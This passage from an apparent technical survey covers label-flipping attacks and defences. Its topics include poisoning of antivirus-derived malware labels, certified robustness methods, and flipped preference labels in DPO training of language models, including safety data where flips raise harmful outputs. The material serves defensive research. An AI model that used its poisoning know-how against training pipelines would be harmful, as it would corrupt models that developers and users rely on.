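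Li and Wang conclude that small-loss selection fails on frozen features because the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap by 53 to 61 percent. In their own comparison, however, small-loss selection picked out correct labels better than the agreement test did. With 40 percent symmetric flips, 95.2 percent of the labels with the smallest losses were correct, compared with 82.2 percent of an equally large set selected by the agreement test. The advantage was smaller with asymmetric flips, where the figures were 82.2 and 79.2 percent.

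DINOv2 may also be less useful for images unlike those it learned from. It had seen many photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using only its features reaches 96.3 percent accuracy on that dataset. For other kinds of data, a developer can train a feature extractor on the dataset itself without using the labels. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026) does this with radio signals, where the task is to identify the transmitter, and then applies a neighbour test. The paper describes the result as immune to confirmation bias because no label affects the features. But the labels still determine which neighbours agree, so the method remains vulnerable to flipped examples that lie close together.

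### Malware labels from antivirus software

Developers of malware detectors often take their training labels from antivirus programs or from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with more than 70 of them. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who submits slightly altered files that the antivirus programs mislabel, so that the wrong labels reach anyone who trains on the service's data. The attack changes the files as well as the labels, unlike pure label flipping, but the changes are so small that a detector trains on almost the same file with the opposite label.

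They chose 60 target files, half malware and half harmless, and added up to 100 altered copies of each to the training data. The labels came from 13 antivirus programs, and a file counted as harmless only if all 13 agreed. The table shows how often eight detectors, on average, misclassified the original targets.

| Poisoned share of the training set | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 56.3% |
| 0.4% | 70.4% |
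| 1.0% | 82.1% |
| 1.9% | 83.3% |
| 3.7% | 92.1% |

The poisoning rate of 0.06 percent that Yang and colleagues emphasise is the rate per target at the highest level. The rate for all 60 targets together is 3.7 percent.

The poison hardly changed the detectors' performance on clean files. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of malware they find with the share of their alarms that are correct, was 97.4 percent with and without it. The 60 targets are a small share of the test set's roughly 48,000 files, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by only about 0.12 percentage points.

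None of the six defences that Yang and colleagues tested had much effect. Attack success stayed between 82 and 87 percent with labels from the 13 programs, and between 89 and 93 percent when Microsoft Defender alone supplied the labels. Five of the defences deleted the most suspicious 5 percent of each class, a large enough share to include every poisoned file. They probably failed because the altered copies of a target resemble one another and all have the same wrong label, so none looks out of place. Yang and colleagues suggest limiting the number or weight of near-identical files in the training data.

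The attack may be harder to carry out on VirusTotal itself. The altered harmless files set off an average of 25.9 antivirus programs, well above the ten or so that dataset builders commonly treat as proof of malware. Altered malware still set off 29.4, down from 52.4, so it would keep its correct label. Getting harmless software classified as malware is therefore the more realistic threat. The attack works only if a developer collects the submitted files without checking their source.

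### Starting from a few verified examples

The defender in these experiments doesn't know which examples are poisoned. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) instead consider a defender who has closely inspected a few examples and found some that are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, they use 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

SAGE measures how similar each remaining training image is to the 22 verified images, using a feature extractor trained on another dataset, CIFAR-100. It doesn't train a classifier on the verified images because a classifier trained on only 22 images would overfit. Each verified image gets a weight of exp(τs), where s is its similarity to the training image and τ controls how much the closest matches count. The training image's suspicion score is the poisoned verified images' share of the total weight, and SAGE deletes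 every training image with a score of at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisoned examples is 0.8, its score is 0.83 and SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to both poisoned examples is 0.6, its score is 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three attacks that each use 500 poisoned training images to target a single test image. SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average, deleted less than 2 percent of the training set and kept attack success at 5 percent or less. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, which still succeeded 13 to 46 percent of the time. The clean examples that SAGE relies on need to cover every class. With two from each class, it deleted about 200 clean images by mistake, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when the examples were chosen at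 random.

In all of these attacks, the poisoned images had small alterations and kept their original labels. SAGE would probably do badly against flipped labels, because its score depends only on the image. A truck labelled "deer" and a similar truck labelled "truck" would get almost the same score, so SAGE would tend to delete both or neither. A version for label flipping would have to compare each image with verified examples that have the same recorded label.

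The one advantage of such a version would be that flipped labels are much easier to verify. Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional inspectors missed over 86 percent of subtly altered poisoned images, whereas almost anyone can tell a truck from a deer. At a noise rate of 3 percent, a developer would need to check about 67 random images on average to find two flipped labels.

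## Certificates that count the flips a prediction survives

Researchers tested the defences described so far against particular attacks, and a different attacker might do more damage. A certificate removes this uncertainty for a single prediction. It is a proof that the prediction would stay the same no matter which r training labels someone changed or what they changed them to. The largest r the proof covers is the prediction's certified radius.

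A wrong prediction can also have a certificate, so researchers report certified accuracy at r flips, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. Suppose a model classifies eight of ten test images correctly, with radii of 0, 5, 20, 40, 60, 80, 120 and 300. Its certified accuracy is 80 percent at zero flips, 50 percent at 40 and 20 percent at 100. A model that always gives the same answer has an unlimited radius, so the baseline at any number of flips is 50 percent for two equally common classes and 10 percent for ten.

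Certificates also work on data that is already poisoned. Suppose an attacker has flipped 100 labels in a dataset, and a developer uses that dataset to compute a radius of 250 for a prediction. Restoring the correct labels would change only 100 labels, so a model trained on the corrected data would make the same prediction. But the developer needs some reason to believe that no more than 250 labels are wrong.

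### Voting over randomly flipped labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, certified individual predictions by adding random flips of their own. In principle, their method flips each training label with probability q and trains a classifier on every set of labels that could result. The classifiers vote on a new input, with each vote weighted by the probability of its set of labels. The final prediction is the majority answer, and p is its share of the vote.

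An attacker who flips one label changes the probability that the classifiers see the original label from 1 − q to q. If q is close to one half, this hardly matters, so a few flips can't move the vote far. With two classes, the majority answer stays the same as long as

r ≤ ln[4p(1 − p)] / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))].

With a 99 percent majority, the formula certifies four flips when q is 0.3 and 80 when q is 0.45. But more random noise also makes the classifiers worse and the vote closer, so the best q depends on the data.

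The vote must be extremely one-sided to certify many flips. At q = 0.3, a radius of 100 requires the losing side's share to be below about 10⁻³⁰, which is too small to establish by training a sample of classifiers and counting their votes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided sampling by using a linear model fitted by least squares. If the labels y are 0 or 1, the model's output for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels,

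α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

and the prediction is 1 if the sum is at least one half. The weights α depend only on the inputs, so flipping labels doesn't change them. Under random flips, the output is therefore a sum of independent random terms. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that such a sum falls on the wrong side of one half. The calculation takes about as long as an ordinary prediction, and the resulting certificate holds with certainty. A deep network has no such shortcut, because changing a label changes the features it learns.

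A linear model needs good features, and these must be learned without labels that an attacker could have flipped. To tell handwritten 1s from 7s, Rosenfeld and colleagues took features from a network trained on the other eight digits. For CIFAR-10, they used SimCLR, a method that learns features from unlabelled images. For Dogfish, a set of photographs of dogs and fish, they trained a network on ImageNet with the dogs and fish removed.

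The table gives certified accuracies, using the value of q that did best at 100 flips on each dataset.

| Dataset | Training labels | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips | Most flips reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 94.0% | 93.2% | 89.2% | 40.9% at 2,000 |
| MNIST, all digits | 60,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 52.1% | 17.1% at 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 71.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% | 12.0% at 400 |
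| Dogfish | 1,800 | 89.5% | 86.7% | 51.7% | 32.7% at 150 |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 62.8% | 59.8% | 53.9% | 44.1% at 300 |

The certificates gave the clearest benefit on the Dogfish dataset. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier, choosing separate label flips for each test photo. Ten flips per photo lowered its accuracy to 29.3 percent, and 25 flips lowered it to 0.5 percent. The smoothed model had a certified accuracy of 80.8 percent at 25 flips.

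Only the test on 1s and 7s came near a noise rate of 20 percent, with 2,000 flips, or 15.4 percent of the labels. On full MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest flip counts in the table are only 0.8 percent of the labels. In the test on 1s and 7s, increasing q to 0.475 raised certified accuracy at 2,000 flips from 40.9 to 63.8 percent, but lowered it to 72.9 percent at a single flip.

Classifiers with these certificates lose a lot of clean accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues report 94.5 percent on 1s and 7s, compared with 99.1 percent for an undefended classifier. On all ten digits, their smoothed model was right less than 60 percent of the time, while even Baygorrea and Gomes's small MNIST network exceeded 98 percent when trained with correct labels. Part of that gap comes from the smoothed model's features, which were 30 simple components computed without labels.

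### Splitting the labels among many models

A developer can also limit how many classifiers each label affects, instead of making every classifier insensitive to flips. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into k separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. Their general version, DPA, covers attackers who add or remove whole examples. A fixed function of each image's pixels determines its part, so an attacker can't move it to another part by tampering with other images. Each added or removed example therefore affects only one model.

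The variant for label flipping, SS-DPA, assumes that the images are trustworthy. It sorts them by their pixel values and assigns them to the parts in turn. The split ignores the labels, so flipping one can't move an image to another part. Each model uses only the labels in its own part but can learn from all the images. In practice, one network learns features from the unlabelled images, and the model for each part is a small classifier trained on those features. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random numbers, so that a model can change only if a label in its part changes.

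A flip can therefore change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so the certified radius is half the gap, rounded down, if the original winner also wins ties. Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and the winner has 700 votes and the runner-up 200. The gap is 500, so 250 flips can at worst produce a tie at 450 votes each. The radius is 250, or 249 if the original winner loses ties. Either is about 0.5 percent of the labels in a training set of 50,000.

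A developer who has only the poisoned data can't always confirm the full radius. If the attacker has flipped 100 labels and each flip moved one vote, the count is 600 to 300 and the radius is 150, which still covers the 100 flips. After 200 such flips, the count is 500 to 400 and the radius is only 50, so the developer can't prove that the prediction is unchanged, even though it is. In the worst case, a radius of 250 on clean data lets the developer verify the prediction only up to 125 flips.

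In the table of Levine and Feizi's SS-DPA results, the median radius is the number of flips at which certified accuracy is 50 percent. The last column gives the average clean accuracy of the individual models before they vote.

| Dataset | Parts | Labels per part | Median radius | Clean accuracy | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
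| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 485 | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |
| German traffic signs | 400 | 98 | 176 | 95.8% | 83.6% |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified half of the test images against 175 flips, and SS-DPA with 1,000 parts certifies half against more than twice as many. Its clean accuracy is also much better than smoothing's. Going from 50 parts to 1,000 lowers clean accuracy by only 1.9 points, because the vote corrects many of the individual models' mistakes. But even with 50 parts, SS-DPA is about four points below the 95 percent that ordinary training typically reaches on this dataset.

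Most of this success depends on trusting the images. Without features learned from the whole dataset, DPA with 50 parts had 70.2 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certified radius of nine added or removed images. With 1,000 parts, clean accuracy fell to 44.5 percent, so DPA couldn't certify even half of the test images against a single added or removed image.

A radius of a few hundred flips is enough to matter against a backdoor, since the FLIP attack of Jha and colleagues succeeded 54.9 percent of the time with 300 flipped labels. A certificate can cover any input, including an image with the attacker's trigger. If an image of a truck with the trigger has a radius of 300, no choice of 300 flips can change how the model classifies it. However, Levine and Feizi's medians are for ordinary test images, and images with a trigger could have smaller radii.

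### Why partitioning cannot reach 20 percent

Even if all k models agree, the gap is only k votes, so the radius can't exceed k/2. With s labels in each part, the training set has k × s labels, and the highest noise rate that a certificate can cover is

(k/2) / (k × s) = 1/(2s).

This ceiling depends only on the number of labels per part, so collecting more data doesn't raise it unless the parts get smaller. With 50 labels per part, the ceiling is 1 percent of the labels. Covering 10,000 flips in CIFAR-10, or 20 percent of its labels, would take at least 20,000 parts averaging 2.5 images each.

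Those 20,000 models would also all have to agree, which is unrealistic with ten classes. A part with two or three labels has about a 23 percent chance of containing the correct class for a given test image. Suppose every model trained on the correct class votes for it, and the other votes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The correct class then leads by about 2,900 votes, which certifies 1,450 flips, or 2.9 percent.

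Levine and Feizi did get far beyond 20 percent on one easy problem, telling 1s from 7s. They gave each of the 13,007 parts a single label and used a clustering algorithm to sort the unlabelled images into two groups. Each model then gave its own label to new images in the same group as its one labelled image, and the opposite label to the rest. This certified every prediction against 5,952 flips, or 45.8 percent of the labels, with an accuracy of 95.5 percent. It works because the two groups nearly match the classes, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which class.

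With ten equal classes, individual predictions can't have such large radii under any method that learns the classes from the labels. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks, so an attacker with 5,000 flips, or 10 percent of the labels, can relabel every truck as a frog. A model that learns the classes from those labels will classify trucks as frogs, so a certificate for "truck" can't cover 5,000 flips, let alone 10,000. Only knowledge from another source, such as trusted labels, could raise this limit.

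### Exact certificates for wide networks

Smoothing and partitioning give a lower bound on the number of flips a prediction can withstand, whereas an exact certificate gives the true number. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues developed the first exact certificate for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). Exact certification is difficult because every choice of flips produces a different trained network, and there are too many choices to try them all.

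Sabanayagam and colleagues use the fact that, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it with a suitable loss becomes equivalent to fitting an SVM with a fixed measure of similarity between examples, called the neural tangent kernel. An SVM's solution must satisfy a known set of equations and inequalities. The method adds these as constraints to the attacker's problem, so a single optimisation covers both the choice of flips and the training that follows.

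Some of the constraints multiply unknown quantities together, but because each label is either +1 or −1, these products can be rewritten exactly as linear constraints. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which standard solvers exist. The solver looks for the flips within the attacker's budget that push the prediction furthest towards the other class. If the prediction stays on the same side even with those flips, it is certified. Otherwise, the solver has found a successful attack.

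The result is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a finite network, it holds with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. The computation is NP-hard and uses three yes-or-no variables for every training label, so it suits problems with few labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues applied it mainly to graph neural networks. For the two largest classes of Cora ML, they used 20 labelled papers, so flipping one label gives a noise rate of 5 percent.

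The study computes two certificates for each budget. In the sample-wise certificate, the attacker can choose a new set of flips for every paper, as in the work on smoothing and partitioning. In the collective certificate, the attacker must use one set of flips for all the papers, as a real attacker would, and the result is the number of predictions that are guaranteed to survive. The table shows the collective results for a standard graph network and for an ordinary network that ignores the links. The figures are shares of all predictions, right or wrong, so they aren't certified accuracies.

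| Dataset | Network | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML, two classes | Graph network | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Cora ML, two classes | Without links | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| Citeseer, two classes | Graph network | 65.6% | 50.0% | 41.6% |
| Citeseer, two classes | Without links | 65.2% | 43.2% | 41.2% |

With 20 percent of the Cora ML labels flipped (four labels), none of the networks had a sample-wise certificate for any paper. Because the method is exact, this means that for every paper, some set of four flips changes the prediction. But these sets differ between papers, and for the graph networks shown, the collective certificate still guaranteed that any one set would leave more than 40 percent of the predictions unchanged.

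The share of certified predictions also levelled off for many of the networks at budgets between 15 and 30 percent. For two of them on Cora ML, it fell by only 0.8 points when the budget rose from 20 to 25 percent. Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know why. The tests used so few labels that they are weak evidence about a dataset where 20 percent means 10,000 flips. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) also considers attackers who change the links in the graph.

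### Exact certificates for larger datasets

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues made exact certification fast enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (April 2026). They regularise the SVM so strongly that every training example gets the same weight, whatever the labels are. The prediction then becomes a vote in which each training example counts according to its similarity to the new input.

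Finding the best attack on such a vote only requires sorting the training examples by their contributions and flipping the largest first. Suppose seven examples contribute 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2 to the score for "cat", which adds up to 7, and a negative total means "dog". Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the first label lowers the total to 1, and then flipping the second lowers it to −5. The prediction therefore survives any single flip, but two flips can change it to "dog".

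A single wide network certified this way on CIFAR-10 has useful certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, or 2 percent of the labels. An SS-DPA ensemble with 1,000 parts can't certify any prediction beyond 500 flips. Clean accuracy again suffers, because regularisation this strong keeps the network from fitting the data closely. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that their setting may not be the best for clean accuracy, but describe the performance as competitive.

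They also improved the certificates for partition ensembles. SS-DPA assumes that one flip is enough to change any model's vote. Their method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many flips each model can withstand, then finds the fewest flips that would overturn the ensemble's vote. If it took three flips to change each model's vote in the earlier example, the radius would rise from 250 to about 750.

EnsembleCert favours splitting the training data into a few large parts over many small ones, because a model trained on more labels can be harder to change. With one type of strongly regularised network on CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert had a median radius of 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong certificates don't require heavy partitioning.

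That conclusion depends on the type of model. Levine and Feizi's classifiers used the same image features for CIFAR-10 and had a median radius of 392 with 1,000 parts. The definitions of the median also differ, which favours the newer figures, because Mohgaonkar and colleagues include only correctly classified images. Their method needs far fewer models and certifies some images against more flips than SS-DPA can. But for a typical CIFAR-10 image, the older ensemble still has the larger radius, and that radius is less than 1 percent of the labels.

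### What a missing certificate means

If smoothing or partitioning certifies a prediction against 100 flips, 101 flips may or may not change it. Part of the gap between the certified number of flips and the number needed to change the prediction comes from the proofs. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a calculation that takes more compute certifies about twice as many flips as their simple formula for the same majority.

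They also attacked their own smoothed classifier to see how much the certificates understated its robustness. On 1s and 7s, accuracy under attack was less than ten points above certified accuracy, so there wasn't much room for a better proof. The true gap may be even smaller, since a stronger attack might exist.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't have to collapse when 20 percent of the labels are flipped, even though no predictions are certified at that level. Standard training still reached 76.8 percent accuracy when BadLabel flipped that many. That figure is an average over all test images under one attack, whereas a certificate has to cover every possible attack on a particular image.

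When an exact method cannot certify a prediction, a successful attack exists. But the proof applies to the infinitely wide version of the network, and a sample-wise attack may use flips that change one prediction and leave most others unchanged.

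## Flipped preference labels in language-model training

Developers also use labels to teach language models which answers people want. They usually do this with preference pairs, in which the label marks the better of two responses to a prompt. A flipped label swaps the two, so the model learns to favour the worse response. Much of the theory of two-class noise applies here because there are only two possible labels. The damage is harder to measure than for a classifier, since a model that writes text has no single clean accuracy.

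### How a preference pair trains a model

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a reward model that gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It assumes that an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability

σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give each response an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives A an 88 percent chance. The reward model trains on the recorded choices with cross-entropy loss. The language model then learns to write responses that score high, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this stage.

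Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. For any given reward, there is a formula for the language model that best balances reward against the penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the response, and β is the strength of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves the margin

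d = β ln[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The DPO loss is

ℓ(d) = −ln σ(d).

Suppose β is 1, and training has made the preferred response four times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected one half as likely. The margin d is ln 8, or 2.08, so the model gives the recorded label a probability of 8/9 and the loss is 0.12. If someone flips the label, the margin becomes −2.08 and the loss rises to 2.20. The difference between the two losses always equals the original margin, so ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d. Flipping a label therefore increases the loss most when the model gives the correct label the highest probability.

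### What stands in for clean accuracy

Preference accuracy is the share of correctly labelled test pairs on which the model's margin favours the better response. Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to an opponent's, with ties counting as half. For safety training, researchers also report the share of responses that a safety classifier flags as harmful. Some papers call this the attack success rate, although it doesn't measure whether a poisoner achieved their aim.

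Win rates from different studies aren't comparable, because the opponents and judges differ. Every judge in the studies below is a model and may have its own biases.

A model trained on flipped labels can also keep a high preference accuracy while its win rate falls sharply. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on the HH_Golden preference dataset. With no flips, the model trained with plain DPO reached a preference accuracy of 98.9 percent and won 87.0 percent of comparisons with the same model before preference training. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, its accuracy fell to 93.5 percent and its win rate to 34.1 percent. Preference accuracy measures how well the model ranks two responses that someone else wrote, while win rate depends on the responses it writes itself.

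### Correcting the DPO loss

Papers on preference learning write the noise rate as ε. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, applies the loss correction for two-class noise to preference pairs. The loss for the swapped order of the responses takes the place of the loss against the opposite label, and random flips again cancel out on average. With d as the margin in the recorded order, the corrected loss is

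[(1 − ε) ℓ(d) − ε ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Since ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d, the loss simplifies to ℓ(d) − d/3. As in classification, it falls without limit as the model becomes more certain of the recorded labels, even when those labels are wrong.

Label smoothing, which Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023 under the name cDPO, gives both orders a positive weight:

(1 − ε) ℓ(d) + ε ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + εd.

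At ε = 0.2, this loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 80 percent, so no single label can push that probability to 100 percent.

The gradient of plain DPO pushes the margin towards the recorded label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that label. Xu and colleagues point out that label smoothing subtracts ε from this strength and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). The table gives these strengths at ε = 0.2 for a model that is 90 percent confident of the right answer. A negative number means a push in the opposite direction. The last column averages over correct and flipped labels, for pairs on which all honest annotators would agree.

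| Method | Push from a correct label | Push from a flipped label | Average push towards the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Label smoothing | −0.10 | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| rDPO | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.10 |

With no flips, plain DPO's average push would be 0.10, and rDPO restores exactly that. Plain DPO on the noisy labels lowers the model's confidence in the right answer to 80 percent. Label smoothing lowers it further, to 68 percent, because it adds doubt to labels that the flips have already made less reliable. In both cases the model still prefers the right answer, but less strongly than it should.

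### Giving each pair its own weight

rDPO and label smoothing treat every pair alike. The newer methods try to work out which pairs have the wrong label, but a single label contains little information about this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest annotators sometimes choose the response with the lower score. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated the resulting limit. Even a detector that knows the true margin d, and considers a flip as likely as not, is wrong with a probability of at least

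1/(1 + e^|d|).

That is 27 percent at a margin of 1 and 4.7 percent at a margin of 3. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of roughly ln n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs.

FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, estimates a separate flip probability ε_x for each pair. It uses logistic regression on features such as the lengths of the two responses, how likely the model finds them and the size of the margin. The loss is

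−ln[(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)],

which applies the flip rate to the model's prediction. For the model in the table above, an ε_x of 0.2 reduces the push from a flipped label from 0.90 to 0.21. If ε_x is above one half, the push changes direction and the method in effect reverses the label.

Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), by Luo and colleagues, uses the same formula with a weight w in place of 1 − ε_x. Each pair has its own free weight instead of one predicted from features, and a penalty keeps that weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set cut-off. The contradiction is measured relative to the typical spread of margins in the dataset. In their language-model settings, the cut-off is 0.85 units of spread, and a label that the model contradicts by two units gets a weight of about 0.64, compared with the 0.5 at which a pair would have no influence.

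*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits the influence of suspicious pairs within each training batch. After the first 30 percent of training, it picks the few pairs whose labels conflict most strongly with the model's ranking and mixes in the loss for the swapped order, up to a fixed total for the batch. It then lowers the largest 30 percent of losses part of the way to the cut-off for that group, which preserves some of the signal from difficult but correctly labelled pairs.

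All three methods rely at least partly on the model's own margins to judge the labels, so, like small-loss selection, they can fail if the model learns the wrong labels early.

### Accuracy of the methods under random flips

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, after flipping a share of the labels at random. Each trained model answered 2,000 prompts, and Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, judged its answers against those of a model trained with plain DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50 percent therefore means that the flips did no net harm. The table gives averages over three runs, with rDPO and label smoothing set to the true noise rate. PLC-DPO, a 2026 method by Cho and colleagues, uses each margin to estimate whether the label is correct, flipped or a tie.

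| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Plain DPO's win rate falls from 45.9 percent with 10 percent of labels flipped to 34.5 percent with 30 percent flipped. With 20 percent flipped, rDPO recovers 4.9 points of the lost win rate, and label smoothing does 5.1 points worse than plain DPO, which fits the calculation above. RW-DPO is 12 points ahead of plain DPO and shows no decline as more labels are flipped. Its apparent improvement at 30 percent is smaller than the variation between runs.

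RW-DPO and PLC-DPO also beat plain DPO when nobody has flipped any labels. UltraFeedback may contain errors of its own, in which case the actual noise rates all differ from those in the table. The two methods may also improve training in ways unrelated to wrong labels.

PLC-DPO's result supports the second explanation. Luo and colleagues found that in the finished models, PLC-DPO put an average weight of about 11 percent on the swapped order for flipped and unflipped pairs alike, so it was evidently not singling out the flips, at least by the end of training. RW-DPO did only slightly better than chance. It flagged about 30 percent of the flips and 11 to 13 percent of the correct labels, so at a noise rate of 20 percent, more than half of its flags were wrong. Preference accuracy also fell slightly with both methods.

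A second pass through the data made RW-DPO's flags more precise, because the margins became clearer. Two passes are far fewer than the 200 in some of the image experiments, so memorisation could still become a problem with more passes.

Luo and colleagues tested their own method and chose its cut-off using one of the runs at 20 percent noise. The PLC-DPO result is somewhat stronger evidence that a method can withstand random flips, because a rival team ran the test using the settings PLC-DPO's developers had released.

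Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on safety training, and they too were testing their own method. They trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which the label marks the safer response, and flipped some of the labels at random. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rate, and a classifier called MD-Judge flagged harmful responses. Each table cell gives the win rate followed by the harmful-response rate, in percent. Dr.DPO is an earlier method that guards against worst-case shifts in the mix of training pairs.

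| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 / 57.1 | 45.1 / 60.8 | 43.2 / 66.3 | 41.8 / 69.1 |
| Label smoothing | 45.3 / 60.3 | 44.4 / 66.2 | 43.9 / 67.0 | 42.7 / 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 / 57.8 | 46.3 / 59.0 | 44.1 / 60.9 | 43.0 / 65.7 |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4 / 17.0 | 56.6 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 24.6 | 52.9 / 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 / 13.0 | 58.2 / 17.0 | 56.5 / 18.9 | 55.1 / 22.1 |

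With 20 percent of the labels flipped, CompassDPO's win rate is about 13 points higher than plain DPO's, and its harmful-response rate is 47 points lower. But its lead in win rate is larger, at nearly 16 points, when no labels are flipped. As the share of flipped labels rises from 0 to 30 percent, CompassDPO's win rate falls by 4.8 points and plain DPO's by only 2.4. Plain DPO had little gain to lose, because Pythia-2.8B already had a win rate of 40.2 percent before any fine-tuning. CompassDPO is clearly the better training method in this setting, but the win rates don't show that it is less sensitive to flipped labels. It does better on harmful responses, whose rate rises by 9 points, compared with 12 for plain DPO.

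The measured level of harm depends heavily on which classifier judges the responses. At a noise rate of 20 percent, MD-Judge flagged 66.3 percent of plain DPO's responses, while a second classifier, Nemotron Safety Guard, flagged 23.9 percent. CompassDPO was the safest method under both classifiers at every noise rate.

When Liu and colleagues tested each part of CompassDPO separately, without added flips, capping large losses helped more than mixing in the swapped order did. They seem to have chosen the method's settings using results on the same model and test prompts as in the table. This probably gave CompassDPO only a small advantage, because its performance hardly changed over a wide range of settings.

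### When flips depend on the content of the pair

Random label flips mostly weaken the preferences a model learns, while flips that depend on a feature of the responses can change them. Luo and colleagues compared the two in simulations where the true preference was a known direction in a feature space, and measured the angle between that direction and the learned one. The angle was about 0.15 with correct labels. Under random flips, averaged over noise rates from 10 to 40 percent, it was 0.38 for both plain DPO and RW-DPO.

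When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the angle rose to 0.59 for plain DPO and 0.57 for RW-DPO. rDPO did no better than plain DPO under either type of flip, because a single correction for the whole dataset mainly restores the strength of the preference rather than its direction. Luo and colleagues tuned every method on clean validation data.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on flips of this kind in language models. They used a logistic model to give each pair a flip probability based on its features, then flipped the labels of the pairs with the highest probabilities. For UltraFeedback, they first removed pairs whose two responses were nearly equal in quality. DeepSeek-V3 judged Pythia-1B's responses against those of the same model before preference training, and GPT-4o did the same for the two larger models. The table gives results with 20 percent of the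 labels flipped.

| Model and data | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 58.6% | 69.8% | 56.4% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 83.5% | 98.1% | 30.0% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 78.8% | 62.9% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 71.4% | 78.1% | 45.8% | 61.4% |

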